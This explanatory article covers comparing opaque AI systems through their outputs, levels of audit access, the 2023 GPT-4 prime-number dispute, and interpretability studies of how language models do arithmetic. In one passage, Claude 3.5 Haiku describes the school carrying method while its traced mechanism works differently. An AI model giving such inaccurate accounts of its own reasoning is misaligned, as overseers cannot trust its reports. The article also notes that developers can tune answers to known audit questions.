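# Comparing AI systems by their outputs when their internal mechanisms are opaque

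## What does it mean to call an AI system opaque, and what can be observed from outside?

Researchers call an AI system opaque when they cannot work out how it arrives at its answers by examining its construction. Most AI systems in wide use are opaque in this sense. A large language model such as GPT-4 or Claude responds to text with more text, using billions of numbers set by an automatic training procedure, and no document lists the rules those numbers implement. People still have to choose between such systems, audit them, and notice when a provider has changed one. They do so largely by output comparison, giving two or more systems the same inputs and judging them by what they return. This method requires no theory of what happens inside the systems, but it does require care about what one is observing.

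### A written program and a trained network

A programmer can test whether 17,077 is prime with a few lines of code that divide the number by 2, 3, 4 and so on up to its square root, and answer "no" as soon as a division leaves no remainder. Anyone who knows the programming language can tell from those lines, without running them, that they give the right answer for every whole number above 1. If someone alters a line, a reader can work out which answers will change.

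A language model handles the same question differently. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and turns each token into a row of numbers. It then passes these rows through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it multiplies them by at each layer are its weights (also called parameters), which are set during training and stay the same from one question to the next. The intermediate results are its activations, which differ with every input. At the end, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. It can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling, or always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Engineers usually record the logarithms of the probabilities,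 called log-probabilities, because the probability of a long text is a product of many small numbers, and adding logarithms is easier than multiplying those numbers.

A neural network's weights are set by a training program, which measures how far the network's output is from what the developers want, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the gap, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers design this procedure, but they do not need to understand the mechanisms it produces, and in almost all cases they do not (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* notes that each line of a traditional program has a clear purpose, whereas developers often cannot match a single parameter to a single trait of the model. Some researchers try to identify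 the mechanisms by looking for circuits, subsets of a network's components that carry out one particular task. When they succeed, they sometimes find a large collection of heuristics, simple rules triggered by patterns in the input, rather than a general procedure.

### Two kinds of opacity

A system can be opaque for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is that the developer withholds the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders send text to GPT and Claude through an API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another, but keep the weights private. The second is that nobody understands the weights, even when they are available. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone with enough storage can download one and read every number in it, but they still won't know why the model calls 17,077 prime.

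A bank's secret credit-scoring formula is opaque only in the first sense, and publishing it would remove that opacity. OpenAI's own engineers face only the second kind when they study GPT-4, while an outside customer faces both. Publishing a model's weights doesn't always remove the first kind in practice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) note in *Model Equality Testing* that the largest Llama 3.1 model is so big that most users have to reach it through another company's service. That company may have quantized the weights (stored them at lower precision to save money) or fine-tuned them (trained them further) without telling anyone. In that case, the customer can't rely on the published weights to know what model they are using.

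### Levels of access

How much an outsider can learn about an AI system depends on the access its developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adopts a scale from software testing that runs from black-box to white-box access, with degrees of grey-box access in between. Three points on this scale matter most for comparing systems.

| What the observer gets | What the observer can do |
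|---|---|
| Text only (black-box access) | Run test sets; search by hand or by automated trial and error for inputs that produce bad outputs; count how often each answer occurs |
| Text with log-probabilities | All of the above; read the probability of an answer directly; use small changes in that probability to guide the search for bad inputs |
| Full weights (white-box access) | All of the above; record and alter activations; look for circuits; calculate how each part of the input affects the output; train the model further |

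Log-probabilities can greatly reduce the number of queries an observer needs. With text alone, an observer has to ask a question many times to estimate how often a model answers "yes". If the true rate is 50%, a hundred answers give an estimate with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and reducing the error to 1 point takes 2,500 answers. Where the answer is a single token, its log-probability gives the rate in one query. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the benefits of deeper access. It also gives a reason for developers to hesitate, which is that outsiders can infer details of a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities.

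The term "grey-box", used for the middle of the scale, has no settled meaning. Charnock and colleagues count further training on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues allow it only at the white-box end. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for cases where the investigator has the logs, the standing instructions that precede a user's text and the records of tool use, but cannot see the model's internals.

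Most outside evaluators currently work with black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this as the minimum access needed for an informative audit. It argues that black-box access yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, that auditors can easily repeat the queries, and that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues are much less satisfied with black-box access. They argue that auditors have to guess which inputs matter because there are too many to cover, that auditors cannot test a safety filter separately from the model behind it, and that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box evidence still has value despite these objections, but the guarantee covers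 only the inputs the auditor tried, and only as long as the public receives the same system the auditor did.

### What a comparison consists of

Everything that text-only access can reveal fits into one expression. Write x for an input and y for an output. Because of sampling, the same x can lead to different outputs, so one cannot treat the system as a function that returns a single answer. It is a conditional distribution, p(y|x), which gives the probability of each possible y for a given x. For a language model this breaks up token by token:

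p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor is one of the next-token probabilities described above. A filter that blocks some answers changes p(y|x), and so does the harness, which is the software (prompts, tools, memory, retries) through which a tester runs the model. An outsider therefore always compares whole systems, and any conclusion about the models inside them requires a further inference.

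Nobody can write this distribution out in full. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and users often ask for outputs of about 250 tokens, which makes roughly 10¹²⁷⁷ possible outputs for a single input. An observer has only a sample. In most comparisons the observer uses the sample to estimate an average score for each system:

S = average of s(x, r(y)), with x drawn from π(x) and y drawn from p(y|x)

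Here π(x) is the observer's selection of inputs, r(y) is the part of the output the observer records, and s is the rule that turns the record into a number. Each is a choice that can hide a difference between systems or create the appearance of one.

Two systems can agree on every input in π and disagree on all others. The choice of r can also hide differences, though less obviously. If one model answers "yes" to a question with probability 0.51 and another with probability 0.99, they look identical under greedy decoding because both always return "yes". Gao and colleagues criticise existing checks on API providers partly for this reason. For s, the observer may mark answers against a key or, where no right answer exists, measure how far apart two texts are. A coarse rule, such as marking answers right or wrong, discards most of the information in the outputs.

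The fourth choice is how large a gap between two scores must be to count as a difference rather than chance. If two systems each average 80% accuracy and their errors are independent, their scores on a 500-question test will still differ by more than 5 points about one time in twenty. An observer has to decide in advance what rate of such false alarms to tolerate, and statistical tests of whether two services run the same model start from that rate.

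### Capability, behaviour and the prime numbers

Capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions, and behaviour is what it does on given inputs. In the notation above, behaviour is p(y|x) for the inputs x that somebody has tried. A claim about capability also covers other ways of posing the same task, including untried ones. A failure is therefore weak evidence of incapacity until the observer has posed the task in several ways. Success is also weak evidence of capability if always giving the same answer would have worked as well.

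A 2023 dispute about GPT-4 depended on both points. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley, compared OpenAI's March and June versions of the model. They gave each version 500 numbers, asked whether each number was prime, and told it to think step by step. Scientific American reported that the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Some users took this as proof of their suspicion that GPT-4 was getting worse.

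Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, found that all 500 numbers in the data were prime. A system can score 100% on such a test by always answering "yes", or zero by always answering "no", without examining any of the numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they tried 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always called these prime as well, and the June version almost always called them composite. They concluded that the models were all guessing and equally bad at the task, and that only the default guess had changed. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that OpenAI might have fine-tuned the model on data with fewer primes. OpenAI declined to comment on the study, and his suggestion remains speculative.

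Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added composite numbers to their own test, so that half the numbers were composite. By 9 August 2023, when AIwire's *Is ChatGPT Getting Dumber?* (2023) appeared, their figures for GPT-4 were 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June. Each figure is the average of GPT-4's scores on primes and composites. Its score on primes still fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while its score on composites rose from about 70.4% to 99.8%.

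The revision supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point that most of the apparent collapse came from the choice of inputs, since 51.1% is about what a system would score by answering "composite" every time. But it also counts against their verdict that the models were all equally bad, because a system that always guessed "prime" could not have recognised 70% of the composites. The disagreement is probably due to differences between the two sets of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit, while the set that Chen and colleagues used included 16,450 and 9,175. The March version could evidently identify composites with an easy divisor, though not reliably. In one answer it wrote that 4,323 divided by 3 is 1,441 with a remainder, when 3 × 1,441 is exactly 4,323.

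It is harder to say whether the June version had lost an ability. It had largely stopped following the instruction to think step by step and gave only an answer. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the March version's advantage came with the written steps. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first phase that developers do not repeat, and that later fine-tuning mostly alters behaviour. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) attributed the result to prompts, saying that slightly different ones were now needed to bring out the capability. This is a reasonable inference from how companies build these models, not a measurement. A prompt that raised the June version's score to 84% on the same numbers would show that it still had the ability.

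Chance does not explain shifts of this size. Chen and colleagues ran the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 twice each on a set of opinion questions. The two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of the questions, and the two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%. Between the March and June versions, 27% of the answers changed.

The same study also asked for computer code, and the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from over 50% to 10% because of the scoring rule. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the rule penalised anything extra in the output and ignored whether the program was correct. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which were enough to stop it from running. When the marks were removed and the answers rescored in a later version of the study, GPT-4's score rose from 52% to 70%. With only 50 problems, that rise could be due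 to chance, but the score clearly did not collapse. Narayanan and Kapoor still did not dismiss the original drop. A developer whose product passes the model's output straight to other software has a broken product even if the model can still write the code.

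## Why is a trained network not readable like a program?

GPT-4's weights contain no passage that states how the model tests whether a number is prime, so someone who had them could not settle the dispute over the prime numbers by looking it up. Researchers have to reconstruct a network's methods by experiment, and they have mostly done so on openly published models and easier problems. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies how four models do arithmetic with two whole numbers, and reports in most detail on Llama3-8B, which has eight billion weights. Its running example is "226 − 68 =", which the model correctly completes with 158.

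Llama3-8B is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. Each of its 32 layers has attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which then transforms the information at each position separately. The MLP does this with thousands of neurons, units that each produce a single number. The model treats every whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens long and the answer is one. The model has to compute 158 in a single pass through the layers, without writing down intermediate steps.

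### Locating the calculation

To find the components that produce the answer, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching, which means replacing one component's activation with its activation from a different input and measuring how the output changes. They first ran the model on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored all its activations. They then ran "226 − 68 =", substituted the stored value at a single component, and let the rest of the network carry on from there. If the model still answers 158 with the same confidence, that component contributed little. The effect of a patch is

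E = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

where P is a probability before the patch and P\* the probability after it. A patch that cut the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, would make the second term 2.

Averaged over many problems, the patches showed a simple flow of information. A few attention heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign, where the MLPs in the middle and late layers do most of the computation. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needs twenty.

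The next step was to check that these components suffice. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activation of every component outside the circuit with its average over all arithmetic problems, so that it no longer carried any information about the problem at hand. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that survives:

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

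Here c is the circuit, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every component averaged out. NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction.

This is the basis for the claim that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. The 96% comes from a formula that compares scores, using only problems the full model had answered correctly, so it is not the share of problems the circuit gets right. The circuit at this stage still contained every MLP layer in full, which made it a large part of the network.

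### From layers to single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the activations at each layer and position. The classifiers succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards, so the MLPs in the later layers must be writing the answer there. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

Neuron n has an activation, the number hₙ, which depends on the input, and a vector vₙ, which is fixed by training and determines which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Researchers can therefore describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it and the tokens it promotes.

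Nikankin and colleagues patched one neuron at a time and found that few matter. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, gave high faithfulness when the researchers replaced the activations of the other neurons in the later layers with their averages. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons for each operation. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for one operation are unique to it, so the researchers treated each of the four operations as having its own circuit.

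A typical neuron, number 12,439 in layer 24, activates strongly on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its vector raises the logits of the numbers in that range. It contributes equally to the answers 158, 163 and 171. Other neurons respond to a remainder (the first number is even), a pattern of digits (a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place) or two identical numbers. Some respond to only one of the two numbers and supply information to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly.

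As a simplified example of how such neurons can single out one number, suppose three rules each add 1 to the logit of every answer that fits them.

| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 294 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 158 fits all three. In the real network, many more neurons contribute, each by a different amount. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so a small lead in logits becomes a large lead in probability. An answer whose logit is 5 higher than a rival's is about 148 times as probable.

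Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They wrote a program that assigned a rule to a neuron if the problems the neuron responded to most strongly overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule should pick out. The program matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one rule. That figure depends on the threshold and on the researchers' own catalogue of rules, as they acknowledge, so it would be weak evidence alone.

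Their interventions are more persuasive. When they silenced all the neurons assigned to one rule, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the rule, and by less on other problems. They also selected neurons for a single problem using only the rules that applied to it. Silencing those neurons lowered accuracy far more than silencing the same number of neurons assigned to other rules.

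### Why training produces rules like these

Training rewards a network for correct outputs, whether or not a person could briefly describe the mechanism that produces them. A rule that makes answers in the right range more likely reduces the error as soon as it appears, even if it cannot determine the correct answer by itself. Later adjustments can then add more rules to it.

In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models learning multiplication quickly master the first and last digits of a long product but struggle with the middle ones. The last digit is easy because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors. For example, 347 × 26 ends in 2 because 7 × 6 is 42. A middle digit depends on many input digits and on carries. Deng and colleagues conclude that models first learn the mappings that need the fewest input digits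 and later add more complicated ones, without learning the general method.

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the same process in Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published copies saved during training. The rules in the finished model developed gradually from an early stage, and silencing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy they examined. They say this makes a separate, algorithmic mechanism unlikely. However, Pythia is weak evidence for how models become good at arithmetic, because on numbers up to 300 the finished model got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama3-8B.

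Ordinary text shows signs of the same tendency. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tried to predict the probabilities that models of up to 12 billion weights give to words in English sentences. They used only the word's overall frequency, how often it follows the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context. These explained up to 98% of the variation. But a rule that predicts a model's outputs need not be the rule the model applies, and the unexplained variation may involve the words hardest to get right.

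### Why a complete list would still be hard to use

A complete list of the heuristics Llama3-8B uses for arithmetic would have 3,200 entries for each operation, many of them shared between operations, and would cover only arithmetic with small whole numbers. Length is the smaller problem, since programmers can work with programs of many thousands of lines because they can understand one part without reading the rest.

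Deleting a heuristic from the network has a less predictable effect than deleting a line from the prime-testing program, because every answer depends on many heuristics at once. The deletion changes the answer only where the remaining heuristics favor the correct number by a small margin. This is why the network still answered most of the affected problems correctly when Nikankin and colleagues disabled a whole heuristic.

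The labels also leave out exceptions. A neuron labelled "first number is even" may respond to most even numbers but not to 226. Nikankin and colleagues examined 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right and 50 that it got wrong. Contrary to their expectation, more heuristics applied on average to the failures than to the successes. The successes differed slightly from the failures in how strongly the heuristic neurons together promoted the correct answer. Someone with only the labels could not have predicted which problems the model would fail.

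To do better, a reader would need to know each neuron's exact activation on the problem and its effect on each of the thousand possible answers, then add up all the effects. The network performs this same calculation, so the reader would save no work compared with running the model.

Some researchers expect this to be the normal case. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) quotes two examples of this pessimism and argues against it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2018 that if simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image existed, people would have solved the problem long ago. Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in 2025 that it may be intractable to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. Hinton's argument may well hold for pedestrians, but it does not explain why Llama3-8B seems to have ended up with thousands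 of approximate rules for subtraction, when children learn a short, exact method.

### Networks that contain a compact algorithm

Networks can learn short, exact methods under some conditions. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which here meant adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network solved the problem with trigonometry, much as one adds hours on a clock face.

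It first converts each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the points for a and b using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the corresponding one for the sine. Finally, it gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. With a single value of k the best wrong answer would score 0.998, too close for comfort. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose near misses fall on different numbers.

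The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Removing the five frequencies made the network no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines, its error on new problems fell. Anyone who knows the formula can work out any answer without running the network.

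Training conditions help explain the difference from Llama3-8B. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on a fixed 30% of all possible pairs for 40,000 passes. It first memorised these pairs and failed on the rest, then became accurate on new pairs only after about 10,000 passes. They attribute this last change to weight decay, which constantly shrinks all weights during training and so makes memorised answers hard to keep. Without any such pressure, the network never generalised. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks and is rarely trained on the same arithmetic problem thousands of times, so the pressure towards one compact method is probably much weaker.

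*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same task.

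Apparent disorder can also come from the method of analysis. Researchers had found it much harder to read how networks do modular multiplication than addition, because multiplication seemed to involve every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the equivalent tool for multiplication, only a few frequencies appear, and the network can be seen to turn multiplication into addition by using logarithms. For instance, when only remainders after division by 7 count, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 can be found by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. The bag of heuristics calls for similar caution, because a different way of dividing up Llama3-8B's activations might reveal more order than a neuron-by-neuron catalogue does.

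### Addition in large language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three general-purpose models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, add numbers. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then turn them into the helix of the sum, and later MLPs use that helix to produce the answer.

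Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching. Inserting the real activation for a number into a run on a different problem raised the logit of the corresponding answer by up to 8.34. Inserting only the nine-number helix instead raised it by up to 7.21, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by up to 3.09. The model evidently relies on something very like a helix. The researchers suspect that it combines the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum using the same trigonometric identities as in modular addition, but they could not isolate that step. They also note that the helix of the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and that their algorithm may be one of several that run side by side.

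This study and that of Nikankin and colleagues both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and their accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The response of a neuron that detects even results repeats every 2 numbers, and that of a neuron that detects results ending in 8 repeats every 10, so both neurons would count as heuristics in Nikankin and colleagues' study and as parts of a helix in this one. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features play a role but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism. The disagreement is over whether the parts combine into a procedure that works for all numbers, which depends on the step that nobody has isolated. Since the same network has two well-tested descriptions, it is also unclear whether a circuit explanation is ever unique.

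In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) offer a third description, in which separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits. In their example, a model is computing 347 + 231 = 578 when they replace the activations of its "units" group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer becomes 573. They conclude that models add by a structured process and "not merely through heuristics". However, such swaps produced the intended sum in only 51% of cases for the units and 33% for the tens in Llama 3 8B, and in 24% and 15% in the much larger Llama 3 70B. The groups are also large, together including about 60% of the neurons in a layer.

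In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, does addition. They replaced the model's neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, then checked the results by intervening in the original model. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which 6 and 9 give a final 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

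Lindsey and colleagues call these paths heuristics, but the model uses them for more than one kind of question. The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number. Swapping that feature for the "9 plus 9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found similar reuse in three Llama 3 models, where a shared core of neurons handles arithmetic written as bare symbols, word problems or computer code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions. Part of that success may be trivial, because the layers containing these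 neurons already hold the answer, but the result shows that the formats share a final stage. A crude heuristic can therefore apply across different formats.

### Beyond arithmetic

Small language models may also use a compact algorithm in a task with words. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) gave the models four members of a category, such as four birds, and measured how the list changed the internal representation of its last word. They hypothesize that the models average the representations of the examples and then multiply the average by a fixed matrix A, which strengthens the features that words in a list tend to share.

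The same matrix worked for categories that were not used to fit it. For new lists from familiar categories, it achieved more than 80% of the best accuracy possible for a method that ignores word order, and a more flexible nonlinear formula did no better. But word order matters a good deal, so even a perfect score on this measure would leave much of the change unexplained. The categories were also mostly familiar ones. The procedure can be stated in one sentence, but the matrix A consists of millions of learned numbers, so much of the difficulty of reading the network is now in reading the matrix.

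The linguists Futrell and Mahowald argue from grammar that current language models "do not rely purely on shallow heuristics". To turn "The boy who can swim will race" into a question, a speaker has to move "will", the main verb's auxiliary, and not "can", which comes first. Older networks learned the shortcut of moving the first auxiliary. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2025 experiment in which models trained on the same sentences with a more realistic objective learned the correct rule. They also cite interventions showing that models represent the nested structure of sentences. Their claim is well supported for grammar, but it is modest, since "purely" allows for many heuristics.

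Claude 3.5 Haiku can use both multi-step reasoning and a shortcut on the same question. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then features for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. They also found a shortcut that runs directly from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step route. On some medical questions, the model seemed to combine many heuristics, not all of them clinically sound.

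The heuristic account is therefore well supported for arithmetic with small numbers in models from 2024 or earlier that must answer immediately. It is much less certain that even those models use only heuristics. The account is untested for most of what frontier models do, such as writing software or working through a long problem in text. Lindsey and colleagues came closest to testing it on a commercial model, but their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

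## Can interpretability methods settle how a network does what it does?

Further experiments may show that either the heuristics account or the helix account of GPT-J's addition is wrong, or that both describe the same mechanism. But the usual tests may be unable to distinguish them, because the main test of a circuit is its faithfulness, and several circuits in the same network can pass it.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

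The function XOR takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A small network can compute it with four neurons. The OR neuron outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and the AND neuron outputs 1 when both are. The "A only" neuron outputs 1 when A is 1 and B is 0, and the "B only" neuron outputs 1 when B is 1 and A is 0. The network adds the outputs of OR, "A only" and "B only", subtracts the output of AND, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1.

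| A | B | OR | AND | A only | B only | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher tests every combination of these neurons, setting the rest to 0, and keeps the combinations that give the correct output on all four inputs. Six of the sixteen pass. Two of the six have no unnecessary neurons. One pairs the "OR" neuron with the "AND" neuron, and the other pairs the "A only" neuron with the "B only" neuron. Both circuits are perfectly faithful to the network, but they share no neurons and follow different rules. The first computes "either, but not both", and the second computes "A without B, or B without A".

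Even after choosing one circuit, we could interpret its neurons in more than one way. The OR neuron is active when the number of ones is at least one, and the AND neuron is active when it is at least two. Every activation is therefore consistent with the pair computing OR and AND, but also with the pair counting the ones to check that there is exactly one.

Experiments on the full network are also hard to interpret. Switching off the OR neuron changes none of the network's outputs, because the other neurons compensate. Switching off the AND neuron makes the network output 1 when both inputs are 1, but switching off the OR neuron as well corrects this error. The effect of switching off the AND neuron therefore depends on which other neurons are still on.

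Networks that learn XOR by training have the same problem, according to a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues that Mahale (2026) takes as a starting point in *Explanation Multiplicity*. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on XOR and similar functions, kept them small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation, and tested two search strategies. In "where-then-what", the researcher first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets it, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic. In "what-then-where", the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for the parts of the network that carry out its steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on the helix is closer to this second strategy. Neither strategy gave a unique result. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several algorithms aligned perfectly with a single network.

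More data would not have helped, because functions this small have so few possible inputs that the researchers could test them all. It is less clear how far the result carries over to language models. A tiny network with more neurons than its task needs has plenty of room for duplicates, and a language model may have less because it has to use the same weights for many tasks. But a language model also has far more components, and nobody can enumerate the candidates.

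Researchers looking for a circuit in a language model must first decide whether the circuit's smallest unit is a neuron, an attention head or something else. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that they then usually assume each unit performs only one operation, and that different methods of analysis can yield different circuits for the same behaviour. It also warns that a search that starts from an algorithm cannot discover one that nobody has specified.

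Which XOR circuit is the "real" one matters for changing the network, though not for predicting its answers. If an engineer believed the OR and AND account and deleted both neurons to remove the ability, the network would still compute XOR.

### What happens when analysts choose different settings

Mahale's own study measures how often this kind of ambiguity leads to conflicting reports. It uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, and a task that researchers have long used to test circuit methods. The model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary".

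The methods treat the model as 32,491 connections between components and search for a small set that accounts for the behaviour. An analyst has to decide how to score the connections, what to substitute for the signal on a removed connection, how to measure whether the remaining circuit works, and how strict to be. Mahale took the options for each choice from published work, fixed the analysis plan in advance, and ran 15,840 combinations.

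In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the chosen standard. A fixed program turned the circuit from each of the other 7,561 into a short statement about which layers contain most of it and how many of the model's components it involves. The statements imitate the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The shares of the different statements were as follows.

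| Main location | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

Mahale then calculated the probability that two randomly chosen combinations of settings lead to different statements:

F = 1 − [ n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + … ] / [ N(N − 1) ]

Here N is the total number of statements, and n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of each kind. F was 73.2%. Its maximum, about 89%, would have occurred if all nine kinds had been equally common. One of the two most common statements is that the behaviour occurs in the early layers, and the other is that the same behaviour occurs in the late layers.

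The 73.2% figure overstates the disagreement about location because it also counts pairs of statements that differ only on size. If size is ignored, 57.3% of pairs disagree. This falls to 27.1% when the comparison is also limited to circuits with the same number of connections.

That last figure is the fairest of the three, but it may be too low. More than a third of the circuits had 5,000 or 10,000 connections, and all of those led to the same statement. This agreement means little, because randomly chosen circuits of that size touch every component and so also all lead to the same statement. Among circuits of equal size with 2,000 connections or fewer, 34% to 58% of pairs led to different statements, depending on the size.

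Some of the disagreement also comes from circuits that few researchers would publish. A third of the statements were based on circuits with only ten connections, which got about half the examples right. Under one of the four measures of success, 3,947 of 3,960 circuits passed, while between 63% and 78% failed under each of the others. Mahale found each setting in published software, but that doesn't make every combination sensible. Still, when all analysts use the same measure of success, 59.4% of pairs disagree, and fixing any other single choice reduces disagreement even less.

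The circuits might have been performing the same computation in different ways, like the two in the XOR network. If so, they would have succeeded and failed on the same examples, so Mahale compared which examples each circuit got right. After adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracies alone, their agreement was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The median pair also shared only 4% of its connections.

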